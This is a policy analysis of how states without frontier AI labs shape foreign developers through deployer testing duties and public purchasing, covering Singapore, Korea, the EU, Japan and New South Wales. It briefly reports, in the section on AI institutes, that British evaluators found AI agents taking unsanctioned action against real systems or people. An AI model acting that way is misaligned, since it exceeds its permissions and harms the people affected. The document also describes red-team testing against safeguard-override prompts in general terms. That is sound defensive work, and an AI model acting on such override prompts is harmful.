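# How states without frontier AI labs can influence foreign developers through local deployers and public purchasing

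## Who can act on a model built abroad, and at what point

A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of these frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Most countries have no such developer. Their banks, hospitals and ministries use these models and are exposed to the risks, but their governments cannot inspect the developer, license it or hold back a release. Only the developer's home government, in practice Washington or Beijing, can do that.

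States without frontier AI labs, or non-host states, include some rich and technically strong countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes France and Canada among them because the models of Mistral and Cohere fall below the frontier on estimated training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). It also includes Britain. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, now considers the sale a major strategic loss.

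A state without a frontier AI lab still has authority over the firms on its territory that put a model to use (deployers), the government's own purchases, and the industries it already supervises. Such a state needs to know whether authority over users and buyers can substitute for authority over developers.

### From the developer to the user

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes a chain in which one firm develops AI software for hiring, a second resells it, and an employer uses it to screen job applicants, who never chose the software. With a frontier model, there is often another firm at the start of the chain, because the developer of the hiring tool has built it on a rented general-purpose model.

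At the top of the chain, the developer trains the model, tests it and decides which safeguards to fit. A non-host state has no power over these steps. That matters because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, training fixes a model's capabilities and every product built on the model inherits them. Nobody can identify all of these capabilities by examining one application.

The developer then puts the model on sale. It can run its own app for the public, or sell access through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet to the model on the developer's machines and receive answers. A cloud company can also host the model and resell access to it, in which case the deployer may have no contract with the developer.

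A legislature can write a law that covers sales of models built abroad. Korea's AI Framework Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The EU's AI Act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers both placing AI systems on the Union's market and using them there. Whether such a law changes what a company does depends on whether the company has staff, revenue or customers in the country that it does not want to lose. Singapore has some experience of regulating foreign technology companies, having issued directives to Meta, Apple and Google under an online-harms law by early 2026, according to Lim's *Assurance as Infrastructure*. The first directive, to Meta, concerned impersonation scams, a very different matter from how a company trains a model.

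A state can use its ordinary legal powers over a local deployer. An employer or a hospital has an address, a registration and perhaps a licence, and a court can fine it. Some states also impose duties on the platforms that carry a model's output. A platform loses its protection from liability under India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries if it fails to act on certain unlawful material.

A state can influence a foreign developer through local deployers. Suppose the law forbids a hospital to use a model unless it can show how the model behaves under attack. The hospital does not know, so it asks the reseller, and the reseller asks the developer. The developer compares the cost of answering with the value of the sale, and may refuse. The state's influence, called market-access leverage, is no larger than the business the developer would lose by refusing.

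A state cannot always influence a foreign developer through local deployers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing involvement, so a deployer who uses one may have nobody upstream to ask. Other harms involve no local deployer, such as Lim's example of a model-enabled cyberattack launched from abroad, which regulators of banks or clinics would not oversee. Lim leaves such cases to security agencies or future legislation.

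### Three levels of response

A developer that decides to respond can change a little or a lot. The smallest change is to documentation, where the developer supplies new information or test results but leaves the product as it was. Schwab and colleagues relay an example from the analyst Christoph, in which a company gives European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and gives customers elsewhere the minimum, although the model is identical. Maintaining two sets of documentation costs little because the company has already paid for the expensive part.

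With a local variant, the developer goes further and changes settings, filters, hosting or features, but only in one market. Korea's Framework Act, for example, requires companies to indicate that generative AI produced an output. A developer could comply by switching on a label only for Korean accounts.

The third level is a model-wide change, which alters how the developer trains, tests, safeguards or releases a model and so affects users everywhere. For instance, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, so a developer that changes these to remove the capability removes it for every country.

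Commentators disagree about which level a given rule will obtain. The optimistic case rests on the Brussels effect, in which one market's rules spread abroad because firms find it cheaper to make a single compliant product than several versions. Firms rebuilt their data systems to satisfy Europe's data-protection law, for example, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. Christoph doubts that AI will follow this pattern, since a company can vary the documents and keep the same model, but allows an exception for frontier models if regulators start requiring changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues cite on the other side, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already operate on the model throughout, and that customising models for each market would cost enough that companies which sign the code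 will apply it worldwide.

These positions are more similar than they look, because both depend on whether a rule affects the model itself. If a company can comply with a rule by producing documents, it will probably do only that. This is a handicap for a state working through deployers, because documents are what a deployer can most easily demand from its supplier.

### What non-host states have enacted

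Schwab and colleagues offer the most detailed count of these governments' written provisions. In June and July 2026, five researchers reviewed the laws, official guidance, strategies and pending bills of nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who bears the duty under each provision and its legal force, and also noted when a completed search found nothing. They used language models for much of the first extraction, a researcher checked each record against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

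The study found 382 provisions in 101 instruments. Of these, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on testing or checking AI. Of the 136 provisions, six are binding, and two of those six only set up institutions. Most of the 136 allow a company or agency to assess itself. Slightly more apply to deployers (43) than to the companies that provide models or systems (40). The great majority of calls for safety testing include no benchmark and no definition of failure, so a deployer can comply without learning much about the model.

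The count covers only written texts, and practice can be stricter or looser than they are. Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI is not law, yet one of the team's interviewees said that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction. The researchers also chose their twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They built their framework partly from the EU's AI Act, which favors the EU in the comparison. The main result is so lopsided that none of this seems likely to overturn it.

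These governments could be seen as having failed to regulate what matters. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, would say they never could have, because rules from non-host states were always marginal to frontier development. In his view, the workable task is to govern how people deploy models. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these states have already shifted to this, since their rules mostly apply to procurement, public administration, platforms and financial firms. Counting provisions cannot settle whether such rules can affect the model itself.

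### Direct duties in the EU and Korea

The EU is one of two non-host jurisdictions that have tried to bind developers directly. Its AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Companies that do not comply can be fined. Even under these rules, the developer may do the adversarial testing itself.

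Korea is harder to place because Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about it. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their chapter on evaluation they count Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as such a duty.

The abstract appears to be right. In the official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". According to legal commentary in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, the minister may support organisations' voluntary certification. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* adds that companies offering "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, should "endeavor to obtain" verification in advance. Park also leaves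 Article 30 out of a list of the Act's obligations. If this reading is correct, only one of the 136 evaluation provisions, an EU one, legally obliges a developer to test its model.

Korea does bind developers, but through Article 32 of its AI Act. A company whose system passes a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Assessing a frontier model's risks arguably requires testing it, but the Act leaves the method to a ministerial notice.

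Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and carry a risk of broad and serious harm. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but outside Korea's rule. Park reports that no Korean model reached the threshold in spring 2026, and outside estimates put only a few American models above it, so for the time being the rule could apply only to foreign developers.

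The maximum fine under Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, which is too small to influence a frontier developer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company can be fined for defying an official order, failing to notify users or neglecting to appoint a required local representative, so poor safety work would first bring an order to improve. The ministry has also suspended most investigations and fines for the Act's first year, which began on January 22, 2026. An order to suspend a service would put a developer's Korean revenue at risk, so even Korea's direct duty ultimately depends on market access.

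In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, which represents OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among others, asked the South Korean government to apply its high-impact rules to AI systems rather than to models, and not to require outside certification. Park writes that the government has considered the alliance's views carefully, in part because it wants to keep access to American technology.

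The ministry's guidelines also narrowed the Act by treating the employer in the hiring chain as a "user" whom the law protects and placing the duties on the developer and the reseller. Under the EU's Act, the employer has its own duties toward the applicant. Park considers the Korean allocation a mistake because the employer often controls how the tool operates in practice. The allocation also exempts the only party in the chain that is certain to be within reach of a Korean court.

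### What the institutes may do

Many governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But the institute tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a developer to change one. Schwab and colleagues find that eleven of the jurisdictions they studied have a body with an evaluation mandate, and that only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

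Singapore's institute has no enforcement powers. The government actively publishes non-binding testing methods, including AI Verify, a toolkit for firms to check their own systems and document the results, and a 2026 starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The only firm commitment Schwab and colleagues found is in the 2023 national AI strategy, under which the government itself will test frontier models. Lim, who is broadly sympathetic to the approach, accepts that a small, open economy cannot use domestic statutes alone to change how companies build frontier models. Singapore holds local deployers accountable and gives them tools to support their claims about their systems.

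India's safety institute likewise can study and advise but has no power to enforce. This follows from the policy in India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which is to leave AI applications to the existing sector regulators and not to regulate the underlying technology.

The United Arab Emirates, the only Gulf state in the sample, is different. Schwab and colleagues record no Emirati safety institute like those in Britain and Singapore, but several bodies there have partly similar roles. The data protection commissioner of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, can accredit outside firms to certify AI systems. The central bank expects licensed institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Two AI-specific bodies, a technology council and a federal authority for AI and data established in June 2026,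 have enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies in the whole sample have any such powers, and one of the other two exists only in a Kenyan bill.

It is unclear how the Emirates would use those powers against an American developer. Chatham House treats the country as the prime example of alignment with the United States because it traded some independence for access to advanced models and investment in data centres. The institutes of Singapore and India can test a model and publish the results, but these are not binding until a purchaser or a regulator with power over deployers makes them a condition of purchase or deployment.

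## Testing requirements for local deployers

A state can require local deployers to show test results before they put an AI product into use. A deployer can produce many of these results itself, or pay a testing firm to, by sending the product questions and grading the answers. But only the developer has certain other evidence, such as what data the model was trained on, how it behaved in tests without its safeguards, and when a new version will replace it.

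The deployer therefore has to ask its supplier, and a customer with enough bargaining power can put the request into the contract. *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (Haylock, 2026) describes January 2026 guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks through other software. In it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, recommends that companies allocate responsibility for security, performance and data protection in their contracts with outside parties. The deployer can enforce such a clause in court or by ending the contract. The state gains no right of its own against the developer and has to rely on the deployer to enforce the clause.

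The developer may send documents or adjust the service for that customer, for instance by keeping an old model version available for longer. It may also change the model itself, but a single customer will rarely justify that. If the developer refuses to help, the deployer has to find another supplier, drop the product or try to satisfy the state with its own tests.

Firms may also refuse for reasons other than cost. Those that do not know what a tester needs may fear that disclosing too much would weaken their security, according to a British government plan carried by Wired-Gov. The government intends to identify what information testers need, since some tests require only documents and others require full access to a system's internals.

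### Singapore's testing programmes

Singapore has focused on the evidence that a deployer can produce. IMDA runs its programmes, all of which are voluntary, with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary it set up in 2023.

AI Verify consists of a checklist and a software toolkit. A company uses the checklist to document how it governs its AI systems under eleven principles. The toolkit tests the fairness, explainability and robustness of AI systems, mainly older kinds that do not generate text. For language models, the AI Verify Foundation offers a separate open-source program called Project Moonshot.

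IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a manual for testing a finished application, meaning a language model together with the instructions, filters and company documents that surround it. It covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that attackers write to override the safeguards. The tester picks the risks that matter for the application, sets a pass mark, sends in the test questions, and grades the answers using a fixed rule, a human judge or another language model. If the results are poor, the tester examines the parts of the application one at a time to find the fault.

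IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, reasoning that a medical tool needs a higher standard than a general enquiry service. But on illegal content and topics such as self-harm, an application should fail none of the test questions. Singapore's government agencies can use a service called Litmus, which has 1,600 test prompts and a default pass mark of 95 percent safe answers. IMDA wants organisations to set their pass mark before testing, but they may lower it afterwards if they document the reason. A careless deployer could set a low pass mark, and the government might not know.

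Small tests also miss rare failures. IMDA suggests 100 to 200 questions for a broad topic. If an application answers 200 questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that answers 10,000 similar questions a month would give about 150 bad answers. To detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers with 99.99 percent confidence, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA estimates. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has only a 63 percent chance of seeing such a failure.

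Most of what is known about these tests in practice comes from a 2025 pilot. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of these organisations were based in Singapore. The testers had to be independent of the deployer and test the application, not just the underlying model. Deployers cared most about accuracy, compliance with existing rules for their industry, and content safety. IMDA did not ask to see the results, so it learned about testing methods but got no list of applications that failed.

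In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Deployers receive guidance, an introduction to a testing firm and sometimes limited funding, and have up to three months to complete the tests. The AI Verify Foundation excludes the underlying foundation models from the Sandbox, and deployers do not receive regulatory approval for taking part. By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). That count starts in February 2025, when the pilot began, so it probably includes the pilot's 17 applications.

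Deployers also need to know which testing firms are competent. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA introduced an accreditation scheme for these firms in October 2026. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the Foundation checks a firm's methods against guidelines such as the Starter Kit and considers its track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months.

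The scheme accredits testers but does not certify applications. The Foundation warns buyers that a test covers a system only as it was when tested. A developer that later updates its model can therefore make a deployer's test evidence outdated without breaking any rule.

In October 2026, IMDA published a second kit, for testing AI agents. The tests cover the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

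The choice to test applications was deliberate. In the pilot report, the Foundation calls existing work on model safety necessary but not sufficient, because a deployer adds its own data and software, and each addition can fail. That is a good reason to test the application as well, but testing only the application leaves the model to the developer's own tests. IMDA tells deployers they can use those tests when judging how likely a risk is, although deployers have no means of checking them.

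### India and Dubai

India's governance guidelines of November 2025 are also voluntary, and less specific. They recommend that companies publish transparency reports, give people a way to complain and adopt voluntary risk frameworks, but they include no official test questions or pass mark. A foreign developer may be affected more by their proposal to hold each company liable in proportion to its role, the level of risk and the care it took. A deployer that expects a court to examine how much care it took has a reason to keep test results and to demand some from its supplier. But the guidelines create no liability themselves, so this incentive depends on how much the deployer fears liability under other laws.

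The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone, has a legally binding certification scheme. Regulation 10 of its Data Protection Regulations, introduced in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. A firm may use such a system for high-risk processing only if the system meets the audit and certification requirements that the zone's data protection commissioner sets. In Singapore, by contrast, a deployer can launch a product despite a bad test result, unless some other rule stops it.

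A thorough certifier would also have to ask about the developer, for example whether it stores customers' prompts or trains on them. The firm seeking the certificate would then have a specific document to request from the developer, and a deadline. But Regulation 10 is a data-protection rule, and a model could handle personal data properly while being very good at helping someone plan a cyberattack. The regulation also binds only firms under the free zone's law, which limits how much business a developer would lose by ignoring it.

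### A customer-service assistant in Tamil and Malay

Fourtitude, a company in Singapore's pilot, makes a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. It prioritized the risk of content that offends the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A similar hypothetical case can show which problems a deployer can solve without the developer.

Suppose a Singapore water company rents a foreign model and builds an assistant on it. A testing firm sends the assistant 1,000 prompts, 600 in English, 200 in Malay and 200 in Tamil. The firm can draw on RabakBench and SGHateCheck for the Malay and Tamil prompts, since both are public test sets that include those languages. The assistant gives 6 unsafe answers in English, 10 in Malay and 30 in Tamil.

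Overall, 95.4 percent of the answers are safe, which would meet the default mark in Litmus, but in Tamil the figure is 85 percent. IMDA advises testers to break scores down into categories, and a breakdown by language would reveal this problem. The grading may also be wrong. If the testing firm uses another language model as the judge, that model may be as weak in Tamil as the one it is grading. IMDA warns that automated judges can share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect, and wants human experts to check a sample.

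The testing firm then looks for the cause, because the remedy depends on it. The firm can run the model without the filters, send the failed prompts through the filters alone, and search the company's documents for offensive text.

| Cause of the unsafe answers | What the water company can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own documents contain offensive or false text | Remove or correct the text | Nothing |
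| The standing instructions to the model do not cover the subject | Rewrite them and repeat the tests in every language | Nothing |
| A filter does not recognise abuse in Tamil | Make the filter stricter, add another one or add a list of banned words | Nothing, unless the developer runs the filter |
| The model is worse at refusing harmful requests in Tamil | Block the answers, pass Tamil conversations to staff or change supplier | More safety training in Tamil |
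| The developer replaced the model after the last test | Repeat the tests | Advance notice, and access to the old version in the meantime |

Even when the model is at fault, the company will probably start with a filter, because it can install one without negotiating with the developer. Suppose the filter stops 24 of the 30 unsafe Tamil answers. The assistant now responds safely to 97 percent of the Tamil prompts, and it passes as long as none of the remaining six unsafe answers concerns illegal content or self-harm. But the model still produces all 30, so Tamil speakers can receive them through the developer's own app or another company's product that lacks the filter.

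The filter also has drawbacks. A stricter setting blocks more harmless questions, and a list of banned words misses unusual spellings. The filter may also come from another foreign developer, since IMDA's examples include Meta's Llama Guard and a moderation service from OpenAI. If the supplier allows it, the company could instead train the model further on Tamil examples, but IMDA cautions that this can weaken the model's existing safeguards.

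Only the developer can fix the weakness for everyone. One water company has almost no leverage to make it do so, but the company has the 30 prompts and the answers to them, which the developer may not have seen. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers in India, and a developer that wants them as customers might act on the evidence for commercial reasons, whatever Singapore requires.

### What deployers cannot or will not test

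Singapore could not learn from any of these tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. IMDA includes weapons instructions under undesirable content, and Moonshot has a public test set with a category for indiscriminate weapons, but these prompts show only whether the application refuses. To measure a dangerous capability, testers assess how much the model could help an attacker who has got past the refusals. That takes specialist knowledge and often a version of the model without its safeguards. If the deployer rents the model, only the developer can provide that version.

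A water company has no reason to pay for such a test, and its assistant would probably decline the questions as off-topic. Singapore's testing bodies know about these risks, since their 2023 catalogue of evaluation methods has a category for extreme risks, but they don't ask deployers to test for them. That seems right given what a deployer can see. As a result, though, a state could enforce every test in the Starter Kit and learn very little about the risks that most concern people who study frontier models.

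Many deployers are also too small to bargain with a frontier developer. CheckMate, another participant in the pilot, is a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp. Advai, a British testing firm, attacked it with 386 handwritten prompts as well as public test sets, which is serious testing for a volunteer group. But if a developer doesn't promise test results or notice of changes in its standard terms, the volunteers can only accept those terms or look for another developer.

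A legal duty to show evidence from developers could fall on deployers who cannot obtain it. The state could exempt small deployers, but fewer customers would then ask developers for evidence. It could also require only what developers already publish, but then no developer would have to do anything new.

Strict duties may also push deployers towards open-weight models. A company that runs a downloaded model can give testers full access, keep the same version for as long as it likes and train it further in a language such as Tamil. A developer that rents out its model may refuse all three, so open-weight models become more attractive as a state demands more evidence. But the deployer may then have nobody upstream to ask, or only a cloud company that hosts the model but did not train it.

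To switch to an open model, a deployer needs hardware and skilled staff, or has to pay someone who has them, and the model may be less capable. Some firms in Singapore already have help with this. CREX, a startup that produces carbon reports for hotels, evaluated its product in an incubator programme built around Meta's open-weight Llama models, with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. The switch could be a good result for a government that mainly wants safe products at home, because testers can see more of an open model. But a government that wants to influence frontier developers would lose some of the customers through whom it hoped to do so.

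Duties on deployers also cannot cover everyone who uses an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. GovInsider reports that scientists revising Singapore's list of AI safety research priorities in 2026 planned to add stronger technical safeguards for open-weight models close to the frontier. Developers would have to put such safeguards in place before release.

### When many deployers ask for the same evidence

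A developer that ignores one water company's request for test results may still respond if a thousand customers ask for the same thing. Running a test and writing up the results costs about the same however many customers read them. A common request can therefore lead the developer to provide the results to all customers as standard, much as cloud companies already give customers independent reports on their security. Small deployers would gain the most, because they would receive the evidence without having to negotiate for it.

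Lim thinks Singapore's voluntary tests could become real requirements as government buyers, insurers and corporate customers start to expect them. Hodes, a practitioner cited by Schwab and colleagues, similarly expects voluntary commitments to become shared standards and market expectations that work much like regulation.

This influence depends on deployers setting the same requirements, and so far they mostly do not. Each organisation sets its own pass mark. In the pilot, testers rarely used off-the-shelf question sets, because deployers wanted to know how an application handled their own documents and customers. IMDA lists making results comparable as future work. It has tried to align the Starter Kit with American, international and Southeast Asian frameworks, which should help, but Lim warns that regional rules could still diverge, leading to duplicate audits and rival labels.

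A shared request is more realistic for facts that don't depend on how a customer uses the model, such as the rate of unsafe answers in each language, how much notice the developer gives before changing a model, and how long it keeps customers' prompts. A developer could send every customer the same document containing these facts, though that alone would change only its documentation.

Publishing models' safety scores by language could achieve more. If buyers could see how often rival models give unsafe answers in Tamil, developers would have a commercial reason to improve their safety training in that language, and every user of those models would benefit. IMDA is developing test sets for Singapore and Southeast Asia that could supply such scores, and it hopes that public rankings of applications will follow. Ranking models would put more pressure on developers, because they can fix the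 underlying weakness. Google and Microsoft already belong to the AI Verify Foundation, so at least some large suppliers want a say in how these tests develop.

Demand from ordinary customers is less likely to lead developers to offer evidence about dangerous capabilities as a standard product. A shop or a water company gains little by asking whether a model could assist a cyberattack, since most of the damage would fall on other people. A government that buys AI for its own ministries has more reason to ask.

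## Conditions attached to government purchasing

A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to sell to government. A government that buys AI for its own ministries can refuse to pay until the supplier meets its conditions, and it needs no legal authority over the developer to do this. It also has reason to care about harms that a water company would ignore, because the state pays for much of the damage if, for example, someone uses a model to attack a hospital's network.

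### How a condition enters a purchase

Officials can attach a condition at any stage, from deciding who may bid to ending the contract.

| Stage | Example of a condition | If the supplier falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Only services on an approved security list may bid | It cannot sell to any agency the rule covers |
| Tender criterion | The bidder supplies the model's safety test results | It drops out or loses points |
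| Contract clause | The supplier reports serious incidents within a fixed time | The agency can claim damages, if it finds out |
| Acceptance test | The system stays below an agreed rate of unsafe answers | The agency delays the launch and the payment |
| Retest after an update | The system passes the same tests with the new model | The agency stays on the old version, if the developer still runs it |
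| Termination | The agency may leave if the supplier breaks a condition | The supplier loses the remaining revenue |

A government has the most influence before it signs a contract, while suppliers are still competing. An eligibility rule is the strongest condition because it covers every agency, and no single official can waive it in exchange for a lower price. But it works only if at least two suppliers can do the job. If one model is far better than the rest, an agency that excludes it mostly hurts itself, and officials will look for an exemption.

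Scored criteria are much weaker than mandatory requirements. Suppose a tender offers 5 points for disclosing safety tests and up to 40 for price. The lowest bidder gets all 40, and every other bidder gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. One company discloses its tests and bids $100,000. A rival of equal quality discloses nothing and bids $80,000. The first company gets 32 points for price and 5 for disclosure, and loses by 37 to 40. The rival would have won with any discount above 12.5 percent, so a developer with plenty of money can avoid the condition by lowering its price.

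After signing a contract, the agency has to discover a breach, prove it and be willing to act on it. Retesting is especially useful with AI because a developer can replace the model behind a service during the contract. But to use a bad result as leverage, the agency also needs the right to keep the old version or leave without a penalty, and a system that it can move to another model.

### Cloud companies and resellers

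A ministry may buy a chatbot from a systems integrator that rents the model through a cloud company. The cloud company has its own agreement with the developer, and the ministry's contract binds only the integrator. If the integrator promises a safety report that neither it nor the cloud company has a right to obtain, the ministry can sue the integrator but still won't get the report. The integrator can also switch to another model, in which case the first developer loses a sale but doesn't change its practices.

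According to Yamamoto's *ガバメントクラウドでの生成AI活用とガバナンス* (2025), Japanese ministries can choose ready-made services on the Government Cloud without running their own procurement. The services come from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Skipping the procurement saves time, but it also removes the tender in which a ministry could have set conditions for a particular model.

Japanese ministries that want to put confidential information into a cloud service must in principle choose one from ISMAP, a government security list, under the Digital Agency's purchasing guideline for generative AI, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026). A cloud company can register the platform on which it hosts AI models, and the individual models then need no registration. That makes sense if the worry is leaked data, because the platform controls where the data goes. But it also means a frontier developer can sell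 to ministries through a registered platform without passing the check itself.

A government marketplace could also strengthen purchasing conditions. If the state listed only models whose developers had supplied certain test results, a single rule would cover every agency that used the marketplace. The cloud company selling a model would have to request the results, and it probably has more bargaining power with the developer than a ministry does. But the company might instead drop the model from the government catalogue and keep selling it to everyone else.

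### Japan's guideline

Japanese government officials must follow *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Digital Agency, 2026), although it is not a statute. A council of officials approved the current version on June 12, 2026, and most of it took effect on September 1. It replaced a first edition from May 2025 and attributes the revision to new technology, wider use and policy changes in Japan and abroad. The guideline places no direct duties on suppliers, so officials have to secure their cooperation through tenders, contracts and supervision.

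The detailed rules cover systems that take in text or speech and produce text, images or speech. For AI agents and systems that generate video, ministries have to apply only the general governance arrangements and the incident procedure. The guideline excludes systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information about national security and public order. The detailed rules therefore leave out some of the systems that could do the most damage.

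One of the guideline's examples is a system that writes and sends email replies without an official checking them. A ministry planning such a system first fills in a one-page risk sheet, stating whether an error could have serious effects, who will use the system, and whether an official will judge the output before anyone acts on it. The system counts as high-risk because nobody checks the replies, even if the subject is minor and only one ministry uses it.

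The ministry's chief AI officer then reports the project to an advisory board of outside experts and officials. The board can recommend safeguards, but the chief AI officer makes the final decision on the risk level. Japan's AI safety institute takes part in the board's work, and its evaluation guide is one of the sources for the government's procurement check sheet. This gives the institute, which has no enforcement powers, some influence over what suppliers must do to win a contract.

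The official planning the purchase uses the check sheet to write the tender. It contains 33 requirements. Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, counts 20 that apply in principle to every purchase, six that earn extra points, and seven that apply only in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system. Under the basic requirements, the supplier of the email system must be able to:

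- name the model and its version
- limit harmful and false output
- protect the system against manipulation
- reduce the risks of a major model update
- design the system so that the ministry can move to another supplier.

None of the 33 requirements includes a numerical pass mark. The check sheet lists suggested ways to meet them, such as testing whether the system refuses requests for information that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The supplier may propose another method, and the official judges whether it is good enough.

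Most of these requirements apply to the finished system, so the integrator can often meet them without the developer. It can block a harmful answer and leave the model unchanged, like the Singapore water company with its Tamil filter. The guideline comes closest to involving the developer where it requires officials to try to obtain information about the training data and methods, but only as far as is reasonable for analysing the risks.

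Ministries would get more from these requests if they all asked for the same thing. In the minutes of the Digital Agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, one member, Yuasa, urged the agency to help ministries make disclosure requests consistently. Others wanted requests about training data to fit the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. A developer could then prepare one answer for several governments, so it would be harder to justify refusing because of cost.

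A second check sheet covers the contract. According to Hamamoto, its nine items include what the supplier may do with the government's data, whether it may train on that data, and how far it must provide records and cooperate with an audit after an incident. Under the main text, officials need only consider including these items. Hamamoto also quotes a note in the check sheet that suppliers may be unable to guarantee a given level of accuracy because performance depends on the underlying model. In such cases, the ministry should instead contract for technical help to improve the system. This is realistic, but it gives the ministry no result it can enforce.

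A ministry that accepts a service's standard terms has even less influence. The guideline's main protection is to keep confidential information out of such services. If the ministry needs a condition the standard terms lack, it should consider negotiating an individual contract.

### Tests, updates and incidents in Japan

Before launch, the ministry must run test scenarios and confirm that the system is stable and good enough for its purpose. The guideline suggests checking for biased or forbidden answers and using several independent testing methods, including red teams, groups that try to make a system fail. The supplier may do some of this work, such as checking the test data and fixing faults, if the contract provides for it.

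The ministry must test the model again when the developer releases a major update or does extensive further training. Officials have to check output quality, bias, security and running costs before offering the updated system to users, though they may take the system's purpose and the cost of testing into account.

If the email system started giving false answers after an update, this procedure could stop the new version from reaching the public. It would not oblige the developer to repair the model or keep the old version running. A developer could also make a smaller change that it did not describe as major, though the requirement to name the model's version at least lets officials see which model they are testing.

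While the system is running, officials look for problems by sampling its logs, where available, and by surveying users. The guideline's examples of incidents to report include dangerous content, discriminatory answers that could become a serious public issue, and false information that harms someone who relied on it. The ministry's chief AI officer reports to the advisory board when an incident occurs and again after dealing with it. The board pools these reports and advises other ministries.

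The ministry should also consider asking the supplier for data and carrying out an audit, and it can press the supplier to improve the system. But the reports stay within government unless somebody passes them on, so a contract clause could require the supplier to send them to the developer.

Ministries may also leave out requirements that seem excessive for a particular project, such as an early trial. A ministry may not need controls on harmful output for an internal tool that only searches documents. Dropping such requirements avoids pointless paperwork, but a developer then faces different demands from different ministries.

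### The New South Wales framework

The Australian state of New South Wales starts by assessing the agency's own plans. Its AI Assessment Framework is mandatory for every use of AI in the state government. In an interview published by the NSW Government, Daniel Ward of its Office for AI said that the previous assessment could take more than 40 hours and let agencies rate their own risk. The new one has 16 questions and takes about 15 minutes.

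The questions cover topics such as how independently the system acts, what data it uses and which decisions it influences. The framework calculates a risk level from the answers, before considering any safeguards. For a low-risk project, it lists the rules that apply. If the risk is higher, the agency must work through a more detailed toolkit, which identifies specific risks, the controls they require and the people who should check whether those controls work. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* credits the science agency's Data61 unit with helping to improve the risk logic and validate the framework.

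The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* classes a chatbot that helps people apply for government services as high-risk, because it may collect sensitive information and influence the advice people get. The agency would need a privacy assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility measures, and would have to submit the chatbot to the state's AI Review Committee. Apolitical points out that an agency cannot decide for itself, after completing the assessment, that nothing more is necessary. Projects with budgets above $5 million get extra central oversight.

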